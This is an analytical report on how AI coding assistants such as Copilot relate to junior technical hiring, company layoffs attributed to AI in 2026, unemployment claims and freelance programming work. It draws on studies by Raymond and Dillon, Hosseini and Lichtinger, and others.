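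A review might also coincide with a firm resetting its budget and hiring targets. Raymond and Dillon checked this by pretending that each review had happened a year earlier, before Copilot existed, and found no significant effect on hiring. The check is weaker than this result suggests because it follows firms for only two quarters after the pretend review, while the real decline shows up mainly in the third and fourth. At two quarters, hiring was 3% lower after the pretend reviews and 5% lower after the real ones, and neither figure is statistically significant.

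A check on accountants is more convincing. Nearly all the firms employ accountants, who have no use for Copilot. A general hiring freeze or a purchase of other AI tools should affect accountant hiring too, but it did not fall after the reviews.

### From 7.6% to 29%

Twelve months after a review, technical hiring at reviewed firms was 7.6% lower than at firms still waiting for one. This average includes many firms whose decision the review did not change, since they had already bought Copilot or still did not want it. Only about one reviewed firm in five had Copilot because of the review. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, those firms account for the whole decline, so their hiring must have fallen by much more than 7.6%.

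The Wald ratio divides the review's effect on hiring by its effect on adoption. Dividing 7.6% by 20 percentage points gives 38%, but Raymond and Dillon calculate their figure differently. They work in log points, which differ noticeably from percentages when changes are large, and convert to a percentage only at the end. Their main estimate also uses quarterly data.

| Twelve months after the review | Monthly data | Quarterly data |
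|---|---|---|
| Effect on technical hiring (log points) | −7.9 | −7.3 |
| Effect on the share of firms with Copilot (percentage points) | +19.3 | +21.5 |
| Wald ratio (log points) | −40.9 | −34.0 |
| Implied fall in hiring from adopting Copilot | 34% | 29% |

In the quarterly column, dividing −0.073 by 0.215 gives a change of −0.340 in the logarithm of hiring. This multiplies hiring by e^(−0.340), or 0.71, a fall of 29%. The average firm made about 55 technical hires a quarter before Copilot, so a firm that adopted it because of its review would make about 39. The difference of 16 hires is less than 0.2% of the average firm's workforce.

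The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. The monthly 7.6% figure is more reliable because it does not depend on the division, but it is only just statistically significant at the usual level, and its quarterly equivalent is not. The July version reported a fall of 36%. Most of the difference from 29% comes from the switch to quarterly data, since the comparable monthly figure is now 34%.

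### The junior coding jobs that firms stopped filling

The decline was concentrated in junior jobs that involved a lot of coding. Hiring did not fall significantly faster across all code-intensive roles or across all junior roles. A year after the review, junior hiring had fallen a further 6.8% for each standard deviation of extra coding in a role, roughly the difference between a quality-assurance engineer and an application developer. Hiring of experienced workers showed no such pattern.

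The next table gives the implied effect of adopting Copilot on hiring in several groups, converted here from log points to percentages.

| Group | Effect on hiring | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All technical workers | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers, all levels | +24% | −22% to +122% |

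Every range includes zero, so the 40% is a rough guide to size. The evidence for the pattern is stronger. The link between coding content and junior hiring would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The estimates for juniors are negative in the four most code-intensive roles and positive in the other four, a split that a general freeze on technical hiring would not produce.

Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four code-intensive roles: software engineering, application development, data engineering and quality assurance. Raymond and Dillon's estimates imply that adoption cuts that share to 52%.

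Firms hired about as many experienced software engineers as before but became choosier. After a review, the share of these hires with a graduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points, and the average new hire had finished a bachelor's degree 1.3 years earlier than before. External hires fell about 13%, while internal hires did not change significantly.

The 1.3-year increase in new engineers' experience looks too large. It is an average over all reviewed firms, but only about a fifth of them adopted Copilot because of the review. If the whole increase came from those firms, their new engineers would have had at least six more years of experience, on a starting average of 8.7. Chance probably accounts for part of this, and Revelio lacks the degree year for about half of the job records. An increase is plausible, but 1.3 years is not a reliable measure of how far firms raised their requirements.

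### Separations, headcount and work in India

Raymond and Dillon found no significant change in separations, which include resignations and dismissals. They estimate a 2.9% rise across all reviewed firms, with a range that excludes rises above about 12%. For firms that adopted because of their review, the range is much wider, from a 28% fall to an 89% rise. The evidence therefore shows no sign of layoffs, but it is too imprecise to rule them out at these firms.

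Technical headcount was 1.6% lower a year after the review, a difference that is also not statistically significant. Slower hiring alone would produce a drop of about this size. At a firm that hires 17.7 technical workers a month, a 7.6% cut in hiring means about 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2% of its 823 technical staff. Raymond and Dillon calculate that the shortfall would have to last about two years before it was detectable in headcount.

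Job adverts point to weaker demand rather than a shortage of candidates. Open technical adverts fell about 14% at reviewed firms, though this is significant only at a loose threshold. If firms had been struggling to find people with new AI skills, adverts should have stayed open longer, but the time they stayed open did not increase significantly.

Hiring did not shift to India either. About 58% of the firms had technical staff there in 2021–2022. Technical hiring was down an estimated 6% in India and 3% in the firms' home countries, but the Indian estimate is too imprecise to show whether offshore staff fared better or worse.

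### How much of the hiring slump Copilot explains

Average technical hiring across the sample fell 29%, from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. The match with the Wald estimate is a coincidence, because the observed fall reflects every cause across all firms, while the estimate covers only Copilot's effect on firms that adopted it because of a review.

Raymond and Dillon calculate Copilot's share of the slump under three assumptions. Copilot explains 10% of the decline if every firm experienced only the average effect of reaching a review, 19% if the larger Wald estimate applies only to adopters that the review persuaded, and 51% if that estimate applies to every firm that bought Copilot. The last figure assumes that firms that bought the tool early cut hiring as much as firms that waited for a review, and there is no way to check that. Early buyers may have cut less because they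 expanded their software work, or they may have cut more.

At least half of the slump therefore came from something other than Copilot. Possible causes include the interest rates, over-hiring and tax change described earlier, but also other effects of AI, such as managers who stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do. The part of the slump not caused by Copilot is therefore not the same as the slump that would have happened without AI.

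### Why the novices' gains did not protect them

These results are surprising because beginners gained most from coding assistants in the field experiments. According to MIT Sloan, the three companies in the experiments by Cui and colleagues ran the trials themselves, giving some engineers Copilot before the rest, and the researchers analysed the data. Not everyone with access used Copilot, so the researchers scaled up the effect of access to estimate the effect of use, as the Wald ratio does. The estimated 26% rise in completed tasks therefore applies to developers who used the tool. Recent hires and junior staff completed significantly more tasks, but longer-serving and senior developers did not.

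Raymond had found a similar pattern in customer support. In her study with Brynjolfsson and Li, AI assistance raised productivity by about 14% on average, and novices gained the most.

Experiments of this kind give people a tool without changing their jobs. A firm can also change who does the work, which is the allocation channel described earlier. Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior coding jobs consist largely of separate tasks that a manager can easily specify, delegate and check, and can therefore give to an AI tool instead. An experienced engineer's coding is hard to separate from system design, judgment about the business and responsibility to other teams.

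Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, turn this idea into a model. They line up a firm's tasks from simple to complex, with juniors doing everything below some point and seniors everything above it. AI then changes the demand for juniors in three ways:

- **Displacement.** AI takes over the simplest tasks, all of which belonged to juniors.
- **Productivity.** Juniors finish their remaining tasks faster, so the firm may need fewer of them.
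- **Reallocation.** Because juniors gain more from AI than seniors do, they can take on some tasks that seniors used to do.

For a task that juniors keep, the labour the firm needs changes by the factor

ρ × (1 + δ)^(σ − 1)

Here δ is the juniors' productivity gain. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the firm can make up for less of one task by doing more of another. The term ρ is at most 1 and shrinks as AI makes the firm's other tasks cheaper. Suppose juniors become 25% more productive and σ is 0.5, because a program needs its code, tests and documentation in fairly fixed proportions. Then 1.25^(−0.5) is 0.89, and the firm needs at least 11% less junior labour for that task. If σ is 2, the same gain raises demand by up to 25%, depending on ρ. The model holds the firm's output fixed, so it leaves out any extra work that cheaper software brings in.

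Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to match job adverts from 1,000 firms to standard O*NET tasks. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI does well disappeared from junior adverts faster at firms that adopted AI than at other firms, though the difference is only marginally significant. Senior adverts showed no such change. The study also found no sign that tasks that had mostly belonged to seniors moved into junior adverts, which is the only change certain to help juniors.

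### Firms that advertise for AI integrators

Hosseini and Lichtinger also measured employment, at 281,111 US firms that are mostly far smaller than Raymond and Dillon's. Because they had no purchase records, they counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for an "integrator", someone who would build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These firms are 3.7% of the total but have 16% of the jobs.

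Junior employment followed the same trend at the adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. Within six quarters, it then fell about 9% at the adopters relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at the adopters, as it had for years. The junior decline was largest in the occupations most exposed to AI. It came from reduced hiring, since junior separations also fell.

Adopters hired four fewer juniors a quarter than they would have if their hiring had followed the same trend as other firms'. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a cut of about 80%, because they divide by the average for the whole sample, about five junior hires a quarter. But adopters are much bigger than the other firms, and the study's averages imply that they hire about 15 juniors a quarter, which makes the cut a little over 25%.

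The timing of the fall in junior employment is the main reason to doubt that adopting AI caused it. Junior employment at the adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, although many of these firms did not advertise for an AI integrator until 2024 or 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers cut hiring in advance because they expected AI to take over junior work, but say they cannot test this with their data. The end of the hiring boom may also explain the fall, since Raymond and Dillon found that firms that later bought Copilot had boomed and slumped more than other firms.

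Hosseini and Lichtinger's results hold when they compare juniors with seniors in the same firm and allow for separate trends in each industry. Before 2022, adopters did not cut jobs more than other firms when interest rates rose unexpectedly. When they measure from each firm's first integrator advert, junior employment shows no unusual trend before the advert and is 8% lower two years after it. This last comparison is the most persuasive because it does not treat every adopter as having started in 2023.

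Both studies find that junior hiring fell and separations did not rise, but they are not fully independent. Both rely on Revelio's data and its classification of seniority, so an error in how Revelio identifies junior jobs could affect both. Raymond and Dillon's design provides better evidence of causation, while Hosseini and Lichtinger's wider sample suggests that the pattern is not limited to very large software buyers.

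### Employers also rewrite the jobs they keep

Counting hires misses changes in what a job involves. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, studied 9.4 million US job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025, a sample of the 188 million that the data company Lightcast collected. One language model listed the tasks in each advert, and another rated each task's exposure with much the same test as the "beta" score. Adverts for the same occupation can therefore have different exposure scores.

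Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. Wang and colleagues divided the fall between two changes: employers advertised fewer of the exposed jobs, and they rewrote jobs to contain fewer exposed tasks. Suppose half of all adverts are for analysts, with an exposure score of 0.6, and half are for sales staff, with a score of 0.2, so the average is 0.40. Later, analysts make up only 40% of adverts, and employers have rewritten the sales jobs so that their score is 0.1. The average is now 0.30. The change in the mix of jobs explains 0.04 of the 0.10 fall, and the rewriting explains 0.05. The remaining 0.01 arises because the rewritten sales jobs also make up a larger share of adverts than before.

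In the real data from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, changes in the mix of jobs explain 52% of the fall, rewriting explains 39.5%, and the combination of the two explains the rest. For senior jobs, the mix explains 71%. For junior jobs, all three parts matter, so beginners may face fewer openings in exposed work and different tasks in the jobs that remain.

Wang and colleagues do not know which employers use AI, so their figures are weak evidence that AI caused the changes. Exposure rose and fell at about the same time as technical hiring, and higher interest rates alone could have changed the mix of jobs. Interest rates are a harder explanation to support for the changes in the tasks that adverts list, because that comparison is between jobs in the same occupation, industry and level of seniority. Even so, an employer can stop listing a task that is still part of the job.

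The results affect how to read the Copilot study, because Raymond and Dillon measured each role's coding content from jobs that began before 2023. If firms have since rewritten some junior jobs to include less coding, the study still counts them as the same role, and its hiring figures don't reflect the change.

### What one tool at large firms can establish

Dillon works for Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. Raymond acknowledges a Microsoft Research fellowship. Much of the other evidence on Copilot also comes from people close to the seller. Two of Cui's co-researchers were at Microsoft. According to Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, a separate study of hiring at tens of thousands of enterprises came from researchers at GitHub and LinkedIn, which Microsoft also owns. It is not obvious which way this would bias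 the results, because a seller gains from evidence that its product saves labour but not from a reputation for closing off entry-level jobs. GitHub holds the purchase and contract records, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis.

The sample also excludes small and young firms, which may respond differently. They have fewer procedures to slow them down, so they could cut junior hiring faster or use cheaper software development to grow and hire more.

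The estimates describe individual firms and cannot be added up to give an effect on the whole economy. If a graduate whom one large firm does not hire finds work at a smaller company or in infrastructure engineering, total employment falls by less than the study suggests. But the estimates would not include job losses at rivals that lose customers to adopters. Raymond and Dillon did not measure pay.

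The study covers a single tool in its early years. Until mid-2025, Copilot had little competition among large companies, which used it mainly as an assistant, not an agent. Anthropic introduced a version of its rival tool, Claude Code, for large companies only in August 2025, and Cursor followed in October. Raymond and Dillon say that agents able to carry out whole tasks could replace more junior work or begin to replace experienced engineers. They say hiring could also recover if managers expected too much of AI, or if firms that train too few juniors later run short of senior staff. The study's finding that separations did not rise applies to that early period and is no guide to the layoffs that software companies attributed to AI in 2026.

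## Layoffs that software companies attribute to AI

The payroll and Copilot studies found that firms hired fewer beginners, but not that they dismissed more people. In 2026, large technology companies cut thousands of jobs at a time, and some gave AI as a reason. A company's explanation is weak evidence on its own, because managers write it with investors and remaining staff in mind. It is more useful when compared with which jobs the company cut and how its headcount changed afterwards.

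### What Amazon, Meta and Block said

Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and announced about 16,000 more on 28 January 2026, during a period of strong business results, according to ABC News' *Amazon to reduce workforce by 16,000, company says in email to staff* (2026). In a message published by Amazon (2026), senior vice-president Beth Galetti told staff that the company was "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", and did not mention AI. Most US employees had 90 days to look for another job at Amazon, which was still hiring in areas it considered strategic. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) described Amazon as the latest of several companies to target managers.

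Meta told staff on 23 April that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, on 20 May. It also closed 6,000 vacancies, according to Ruwitch's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). Janelle Gale, Meta's head of personnel, wrote that the cuts would make the company more efficient and help "offset the other investments we're making", which Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) took to mean its heavy spending on AI. HR Reporter's *Meta reassigning 7,000 workers to AI roles amid layoffs* reported that a second memo moved 7,000 other employees to AI projects and removed some managers. Engineering and product teams lost the most people, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*.

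Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, attributed its layoffs to AI most directly. On 26 February, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut its workforce from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He told shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" and that a much smaller team using Block's own tools could do more (Fortune, 2026).

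### Four explanations and what they predict

Layoffs that a software company attributes to AI have several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. AI may already do the work of the people laid off, or managers may only expect it to. The company may need savings to pay for AI equipment, or it may have hired too many people during the pandemic boom and prefer blaming AI to admitting its mistake.

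| Explanation | Later headcount | Rehiring | Roles cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work | Stays down while output holds or grows | Little in the same roles | Roles made up of tasks AI does well, such as routine coding |
| Managers expect AI to do the work | Partly recovers if AI disappoints | Likely where work piles up | Broad cuts, before anyone has measured the gains |
| The company needs savings for AI equipment | Falls as AI spending rises | Some, mainly into AI teams | Expensive staff and low-priority projects, whether or not AI can replace them |
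| The company is correcting over-hiring | Returns to its pre-boom path, then levels off | Normal replacement hiring resumes | Teams and management layers that grew fastest |

A lasting fall in headcount could result from either automation or a correction of over-hiring, so the roles cut and the company's output are better evidence of the cause. A layoff can also have several causes. Rehiring will be a better test in 2027 than it is now, because companies rarely rebuild a team within months of paying severance.

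Amazon fits the over-hiring explanation best. It cut corporate staff and management layers after what Retail Insight Network calls rapid expansion during the pandemic. But Amazon did not blame AI in its January message, so this is not a case of a company blaming AI for cuts caused by over-hiring. Amazon could also have made the same cuts to pay for data centres, though Galetti did not mention this.

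Meta is the clearest case of cutting staff while spending on AI, but the savings are small next to the spending. IBTimes UK puts the lower end of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at $125 billion. Assuming each employee costs $400,000 a year, laying off 8,000 people and leaving 6,000 jobs unfilled would save $5.6 billion a year, or about 4% of that amount. The savings would offset a larger share of the annual reduction in profit, because companies spread the cost of equipment over several years.

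The loss of engineers at Meta also fits the two explanations that involve AI doing the work. The Next Web's *Meta is cutting 8,000 jobs to pay for AI* (2026) reports that Meta records employees' keystrokes to train AI agents, which suggests managers expect agents to do more of the work. Meta had 77,986 employees at the end of March, so the 8,000 dismissals alone would leave about 70,000. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, according to VCPost (2026), although The Next Web had reported plans for further cuts in the second half of the year.

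**Block** could justify its cut through automation alone only if each remaining employee produced 67% more, since 6,000 people would be doing the work of 10,000. Copilot's 26% gain in completed tasks, from the field experiments described earlier, would justify cutting about a fifth of the staff if it applied to every job. The newer agents are much better, and Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Estrada (2026), in *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, that tools such as Block's own Goose gave leaders confidence in smaller teams, but that is closer to an expectation than to a measured gain.

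Block had other reasons to shrink. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. Less than three weeks before the announcement, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported that up to 10% of staff might lose their jobs through performance reviews and a wider overhaul. Dorsey called the larger cut a "choice" to reposition the company, according to Digital Transactions' *Block Slashes Its Workforce as It Goes All in on AI* (2026). Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day, which gives other managers a reason to mention AI whether or not it caused their cuts.

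### How Goldman Sachs and Challenger count AI layoffs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that US-based employers announce, along with the reasons they give. The share that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. The March figure below comes from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*, the May and October figures from Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and the November figure from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on Challenger's data.

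| Month in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| March | 15,341 | 25% |
| May | 38,579 | about 40% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

The monthly count of job cuts that employers attributed to AI fell by 97% between May and October, then rose sixteenfold in a month. A few large announcements can move the count that much without a matching change in AI's ability to replace workers, so a yearly total is more informative than any single month. From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of all cuts. In the same months of 2025, they attributed 54,694 cuts to AI, less than 5% of the total, according to BenefitsPRO (2025).

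Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs at Goldman Sachs count 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies announced and explicitly attributed to AI. The count excludes hiring freezes and attrition. Block's 4,000 layoffs would qualify, but Amazon's 16,000 would not, based on its January message. Meta's 8,000 are borderline because Gale gave investments as the reason.

Challenger's running total since 2023, 214,218 through November, implies about 193,000 through October. That total and Goldman's are within about 8% of each other, but this does not confirm that AI caused the layoffs, since both counts depend on what companies say. In June, Goldman's economists used a model to estimate that AI's net effect was about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the industries it affects. Their count of announced layoffs averages about 5,000 a month. The gap is consistent with most displacement coming from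 jobs left unfilled, though the model and the count measure different things.

Technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts for all reasons through November, about 25,000 (16%) more than a year earlier, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000 across all sectors. Some of the increase in AI-attributed cuts came from other industries, but the difference is large enough to suggest that technology companies now cite AI for cuts they would once have explained in another way.

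In November, the companies that cited AI as a reason for layoffs included insurers and consumer goods makers, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Such cuts will take years, so a monthly count of announced layoffs is a poor measure of how many people lost their jobs that month.

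### AI layoffs beside the whole labour market

Announced layoffs fell in 2026 even as the number attributed to AI more than doubled. Employers announced 692,510 cuts through November, 41% fewer than a year earlier. Much of the fall came from the federal government, which had announced large cuts in early 2025. Excluding government jobs, the total still fell by roughly a quarter. If AI were adding layoffs to the usual number, the total should have risen, unless other causes weakened at the same time.

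Cuts attributed to AI are also few compared with ordinary job loss. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reports that new weekly claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969. Even that week's claims outnumbered the AI cuts that employers announced in eleven months, and claims leave out laid-off workers who never apply.

The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November. However, employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern of few layoffs and little hiring in ADP's payroll records. Unemployment can be high in a small group even when the overall rate is low. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment among young technology workers is now higher than among technology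 workers as a whole.

### Unemployment claims in California

The best evidence on who is losing jobs comes from California, where unemployment insurance records show each claimant's former occupation and education. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) matched new claims to the "beta" exposure score and to a score of actual Claude use. They found no statewide rise in claims from exposed occupations between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. In an October update to its *California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026), the California Policy Lab reported about 49,800 claims a month from the quarter of occupations with the highest "beta" scores, slightly fewer than in September.

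Claims did rise among graduates in exposed occupations. Those whose highest degree was a bachelor's filed about 13,000 claims in November 2022 and more than 22,000 in July 2023. Monthly claims had fallen to about 16,000 by May 2026, still 23% above the November 2022 level. Claims from exposed occupations also rose by more than 50% in the San Francisco Bay Area and remained high. Claims rose less among graduates in less exposed occupations.

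Hyman and colleagues do not conclude that AI caused this rise, and the timing of the peak is a reason for caution. In mid-2023, technology companies were still laying off people they had hired in the pandemic hiring boom, and few had reorganised their work around AI. The average exposure of Bay Area claimants had started to climb several months before ChatGPT came out. The figures are also numbers of claims, not layoff rates, so they could rise because more graduates worked in these occupations. The high level of claims in 2025 and 2026 is harder to attribute to the pandemic.

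Hyman and colleagues checked whether mass layoffs show up in benefit records, using six employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. They took the planned dates from WARN notices, the advance warnings of mass layoffs that US law requires. Claims from these employers ran at about 100 a week beforehand and jumped in the week of the layoffs. About 58% of the affected workers claimed benefits within ten weeks. Layoffs of this kind therefore show up in the records, but the check cannot show that AI caused them, because the researchers chose the employers from company statements and press coverage.

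Young people are the main group missing from unemployment claims data, because graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim benefits and recent hires may not have worked long enough to qualify. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) therefore adds the LinkedIn profiles of about 10.6 million people. Graduates from 2022 onwards took longer to find jobs in AI-exposed occupations, but the deterioration began months before ChatGPT's release.

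### Why separations can stay flat while announcements rise

Dismissals can increase without a rise in separations, because separations also include resignations. Suppose a firm normally has 120 resignations and 30 dismissals a year. If other firms stop hiring, fewer people risk leaving, and resignations might fall to 90. The firm could then double its dismissals to 60 and still record 150 separations. People who resign mostly don't appear in unemployment benefit claims, which may be why Hyman and colleagues found more job loss among exposed graduates while ADP's records show separations falling.

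The studies also mostly cover earlier years. Both studies of firms that adopted AI end by mid-2025, but two-thirds of the job cuts that Challenger has attributed to AI since 2023 came in 2026. The ADP records extend late enough to cover Block's layoffs but barely late enough to cover Meta's, and the sample may not include either company.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports Briggs's finding that companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for downturns. If they do so again in the next recession, the current calm in unemployment claims is a poor guide to how many jobs AI will eventually remove. Amazon and Block do not fit this pattern, because they made their cuts while business was good.

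## Freelancers, contractors and the debate over precarious work

Counts of hires and layoffs mostly cover salaried jobs. They leave out freelancers and do not measure whether the remaining jobs have become less secure, a process called precarisation. In 2009 the American sociologist Arne Kalleberg described precarious work as uncertain, unpredictable and risky from the worker's point of view. In *The Precariat* (2011), the British economist Guy Standing listed seven kinds of security that a growing class of workers lacks, including protection against dismissal, a steady income, chances to learn skills and a collective voice.

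A job can become less secure in one respect and more secure in another, so it helps to measure five parts separately:

- **Contract.** Whether the worker is a permanent employee, an agency worker or a freelancer, and how easily the employer can end the arrangement.
- **Hours.** Whether there is enough work, and whether the worker can predict how much.
- **Pay.** How much the worker earns, and how steadily.
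- **Control.** How much say the worker has over tools, methods and pace, and how closely managers watch.
- **Prospects.** Whether the job leads to a better one.

### Why programmers seemed exempt

Programmers long seemed exempt from precarious work because they were scarce. JS Tan, who has spent years trying to unionise the industry, recalls in Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) that engineers who were treated badly could leave for another job, so employers offered perks and a lot of freedom. Petcoff and Tarnoff (2021) add in *Tech Workers at Every Level Can Organize to Build Power* that many tech workers identify with management, although parts of their work resemble ordinary wage labour.

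This security never extended to everyone in the industry. Contract workers became the majority of global staff at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2018, according to Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024). The magazine Logic reported that Google's contract and temporary workers earned less and received fewer benefits than its full-time employees. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 44 people organising US tech workers, links the recent union drives to the "growing precarity" of the workforce.

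### Freelance work after ChatGPT

On platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, a client posts a job, freelancers bid for it, and the contract usually ends when the freelancer delivers. Freelancers have no notice period and earn nothing between projects. Clients can stop hiring immediately, so these platforms provided economists' first evidence of AI's effect on work.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than freelancers in less affected occupations. Programmers were not in the exposed group. The average freelancer earned about $200 a month on the platform, so the loss was about $10 a month. Highly rated freelancers fared no better than others and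 possibly worse. The data came from profiles that were active in April 2023, so they miss anyone who had already left.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found in *Who is AI replacing?* that posts for writing and coding jobs on another large platform fell 21% relative to "manual-intensive" jobs within eight months of ChatGPT's release. In their 2024 working paper, they estimated a fall of 30% for writing and 21% for software, app and web development. Their data cover July 2021 to July 2023, and the main sample has 1.2 million fixed-price posts.

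The size of the effect depends on the comparison group, which consists of data entry, audio and video work. The published averages imply that weekly software posts in a typical country fell about 30% after ChatGPT's release, while posts in the comparison group fell about 12%. Software posts were therefore about a fifth lower than they would have been had they followed the comparison group. The gap would be about 11% against data entry alone and 25% against video alone. Data entry is also an odd choice for a group meant to represent work that AI cannot easily do.

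The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and paid more, but more freelancers competed for each one. Average pay is a poor measure of how freelancers fared because it rises when the lowest-paid jobs disappear.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than 3 million freelance job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups of skills. They used GPT-4o, checked by hand, to label each group as replaceable by language models, complementary to them or unaffected. Posts for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell 25% relative to posts for unaffected skills. The absolute fall was 7%, so most of the gap reflects growth in posts for unaffected skills. The losses were mostly in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Posts for machine-learning work rose 24%, and posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled.

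The two studies reach different results for programming partly because they categorize it differently. Demirci and colleagues treat software, app and web development as one category that is prone to automation. Teutloff and colleagues split it into narrower skills, classify much of it as complementary to AI, and find that some kinds grew substantially. But they find that clients posted fewer jobs for novices in complementary fields. Both studies end in 2023, before coding agents could take on whole tasks.

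### Coding work on Upwork in 2025 and 2026

The most recent figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by staff at OpenAI and Upwork, both of which have an interest in the result. It gives each type of work as a share of all Upwork job posts.

| Type of work | Change in share, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 (percentage points) |
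|---|---|
| Mobile development | +2.27 |
| Software testing | +0.58 |
| Scripts and utilities | −0.35 |
| Web and mobile design | −0.68 |
| Web development | −1.98 |

The gains and losses nearly cancel out, so software work as a whole kept its share while demand moved from websites to mobile apps. These figures do not show whether the amount of work rose or fell, because software can keep its share of a shrinking market. Upwork posts overall did fall between early 2023 and early 2025, at less than half the rate of posts for content writing.

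Projects that involve AI have larger budgets but almost the same hourly rates. Among fixed-price jobs of the same type posted in the same month, AI-related ones had budgets 52% larger. On hourly contracts, clients bought 41% more hours in the first 90 days but offered only 1.5% more per hour. *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (Stephany, 2026), an essay on online freelancing, reports a premium of around 40% for freelancers with AI skills. The figures are compatible if AI skills mainly bring bigger projects, though freelancers with rare skills may also charge more for every kind of job.

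Clients can cite AI to push prices down even when they do not use it for the job. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. One, who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing, said clients justified lower offers with "I can do this with AI, too." Hasan describes an "adoption bind" in which each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but competitors' and clients' use of the same tools lowers the price of the work.

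The evidence for such a bind in programming is weak. Only three of the 30 described price pressure directly, and none of them was among the nine software freelancers. One web developer said that clients often build 60% to 70% of a project with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it. That leaves work for experienced developers but removes the easy work a beginner could have done.

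AI also makes it harder for good freelancers to stand out. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) compares applications for coding jobs on one platform before and after language models became available. Employers used to pay more for workers who sent tailored applications, but stopped doing so once AI could write them. In the study's simulation of a market where applications no longer provide this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

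### Programmers who train AI models

AI companies also hire programmers to produce training data for their models. A programmer may write a solution to a problem and explain each step, or grade several of a model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. In January 2023, Semafor reported that OpenAI had taken on about 1,000 remote contractors over six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. About 40% of them were programmers creating examples of software engineering for OpenAI's models. One developer in South America had completed an unpaid five-hour coding test.

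Writing training examples for AI models is a new source of demand for programmers, but it is usually insecure. A contract can end when the company has enough data, and companies need fewer new examples of a type of problem once a model has learned to solve it. Specialists can earn good pay because companies need harder problems as models improve. Public data on how many programmers do this work, what they earn and how long their projects last are too limited to show whether it makes up for lost freelance coding.

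### Workload, monitoring and compulsory AI use

Freelancers' control over their work may be changing because clients now hire some of them to repair AI output. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) draws on an ongoing interview study in which freelancers say clients pay less for these repairs than they once paid for original work. Translators went through the same change earlier, when clients began paying them a reduced rate to correct machine drafts. Correcting a draft can take more care than translating from scratch, because mistakes are hard to spot in fluent text.

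Rajpal argues by analogy that software is following translation, but does not measure programmers' pay. The Upwork figures on hourly rates show no sign of a general discount for AI-related work, though they do not separate repair jobs from others. The claim that checking is hard has better support. A senior engineer in a Korean interview study said that, with AI, code takes very little effort to produce but a lot to verify.

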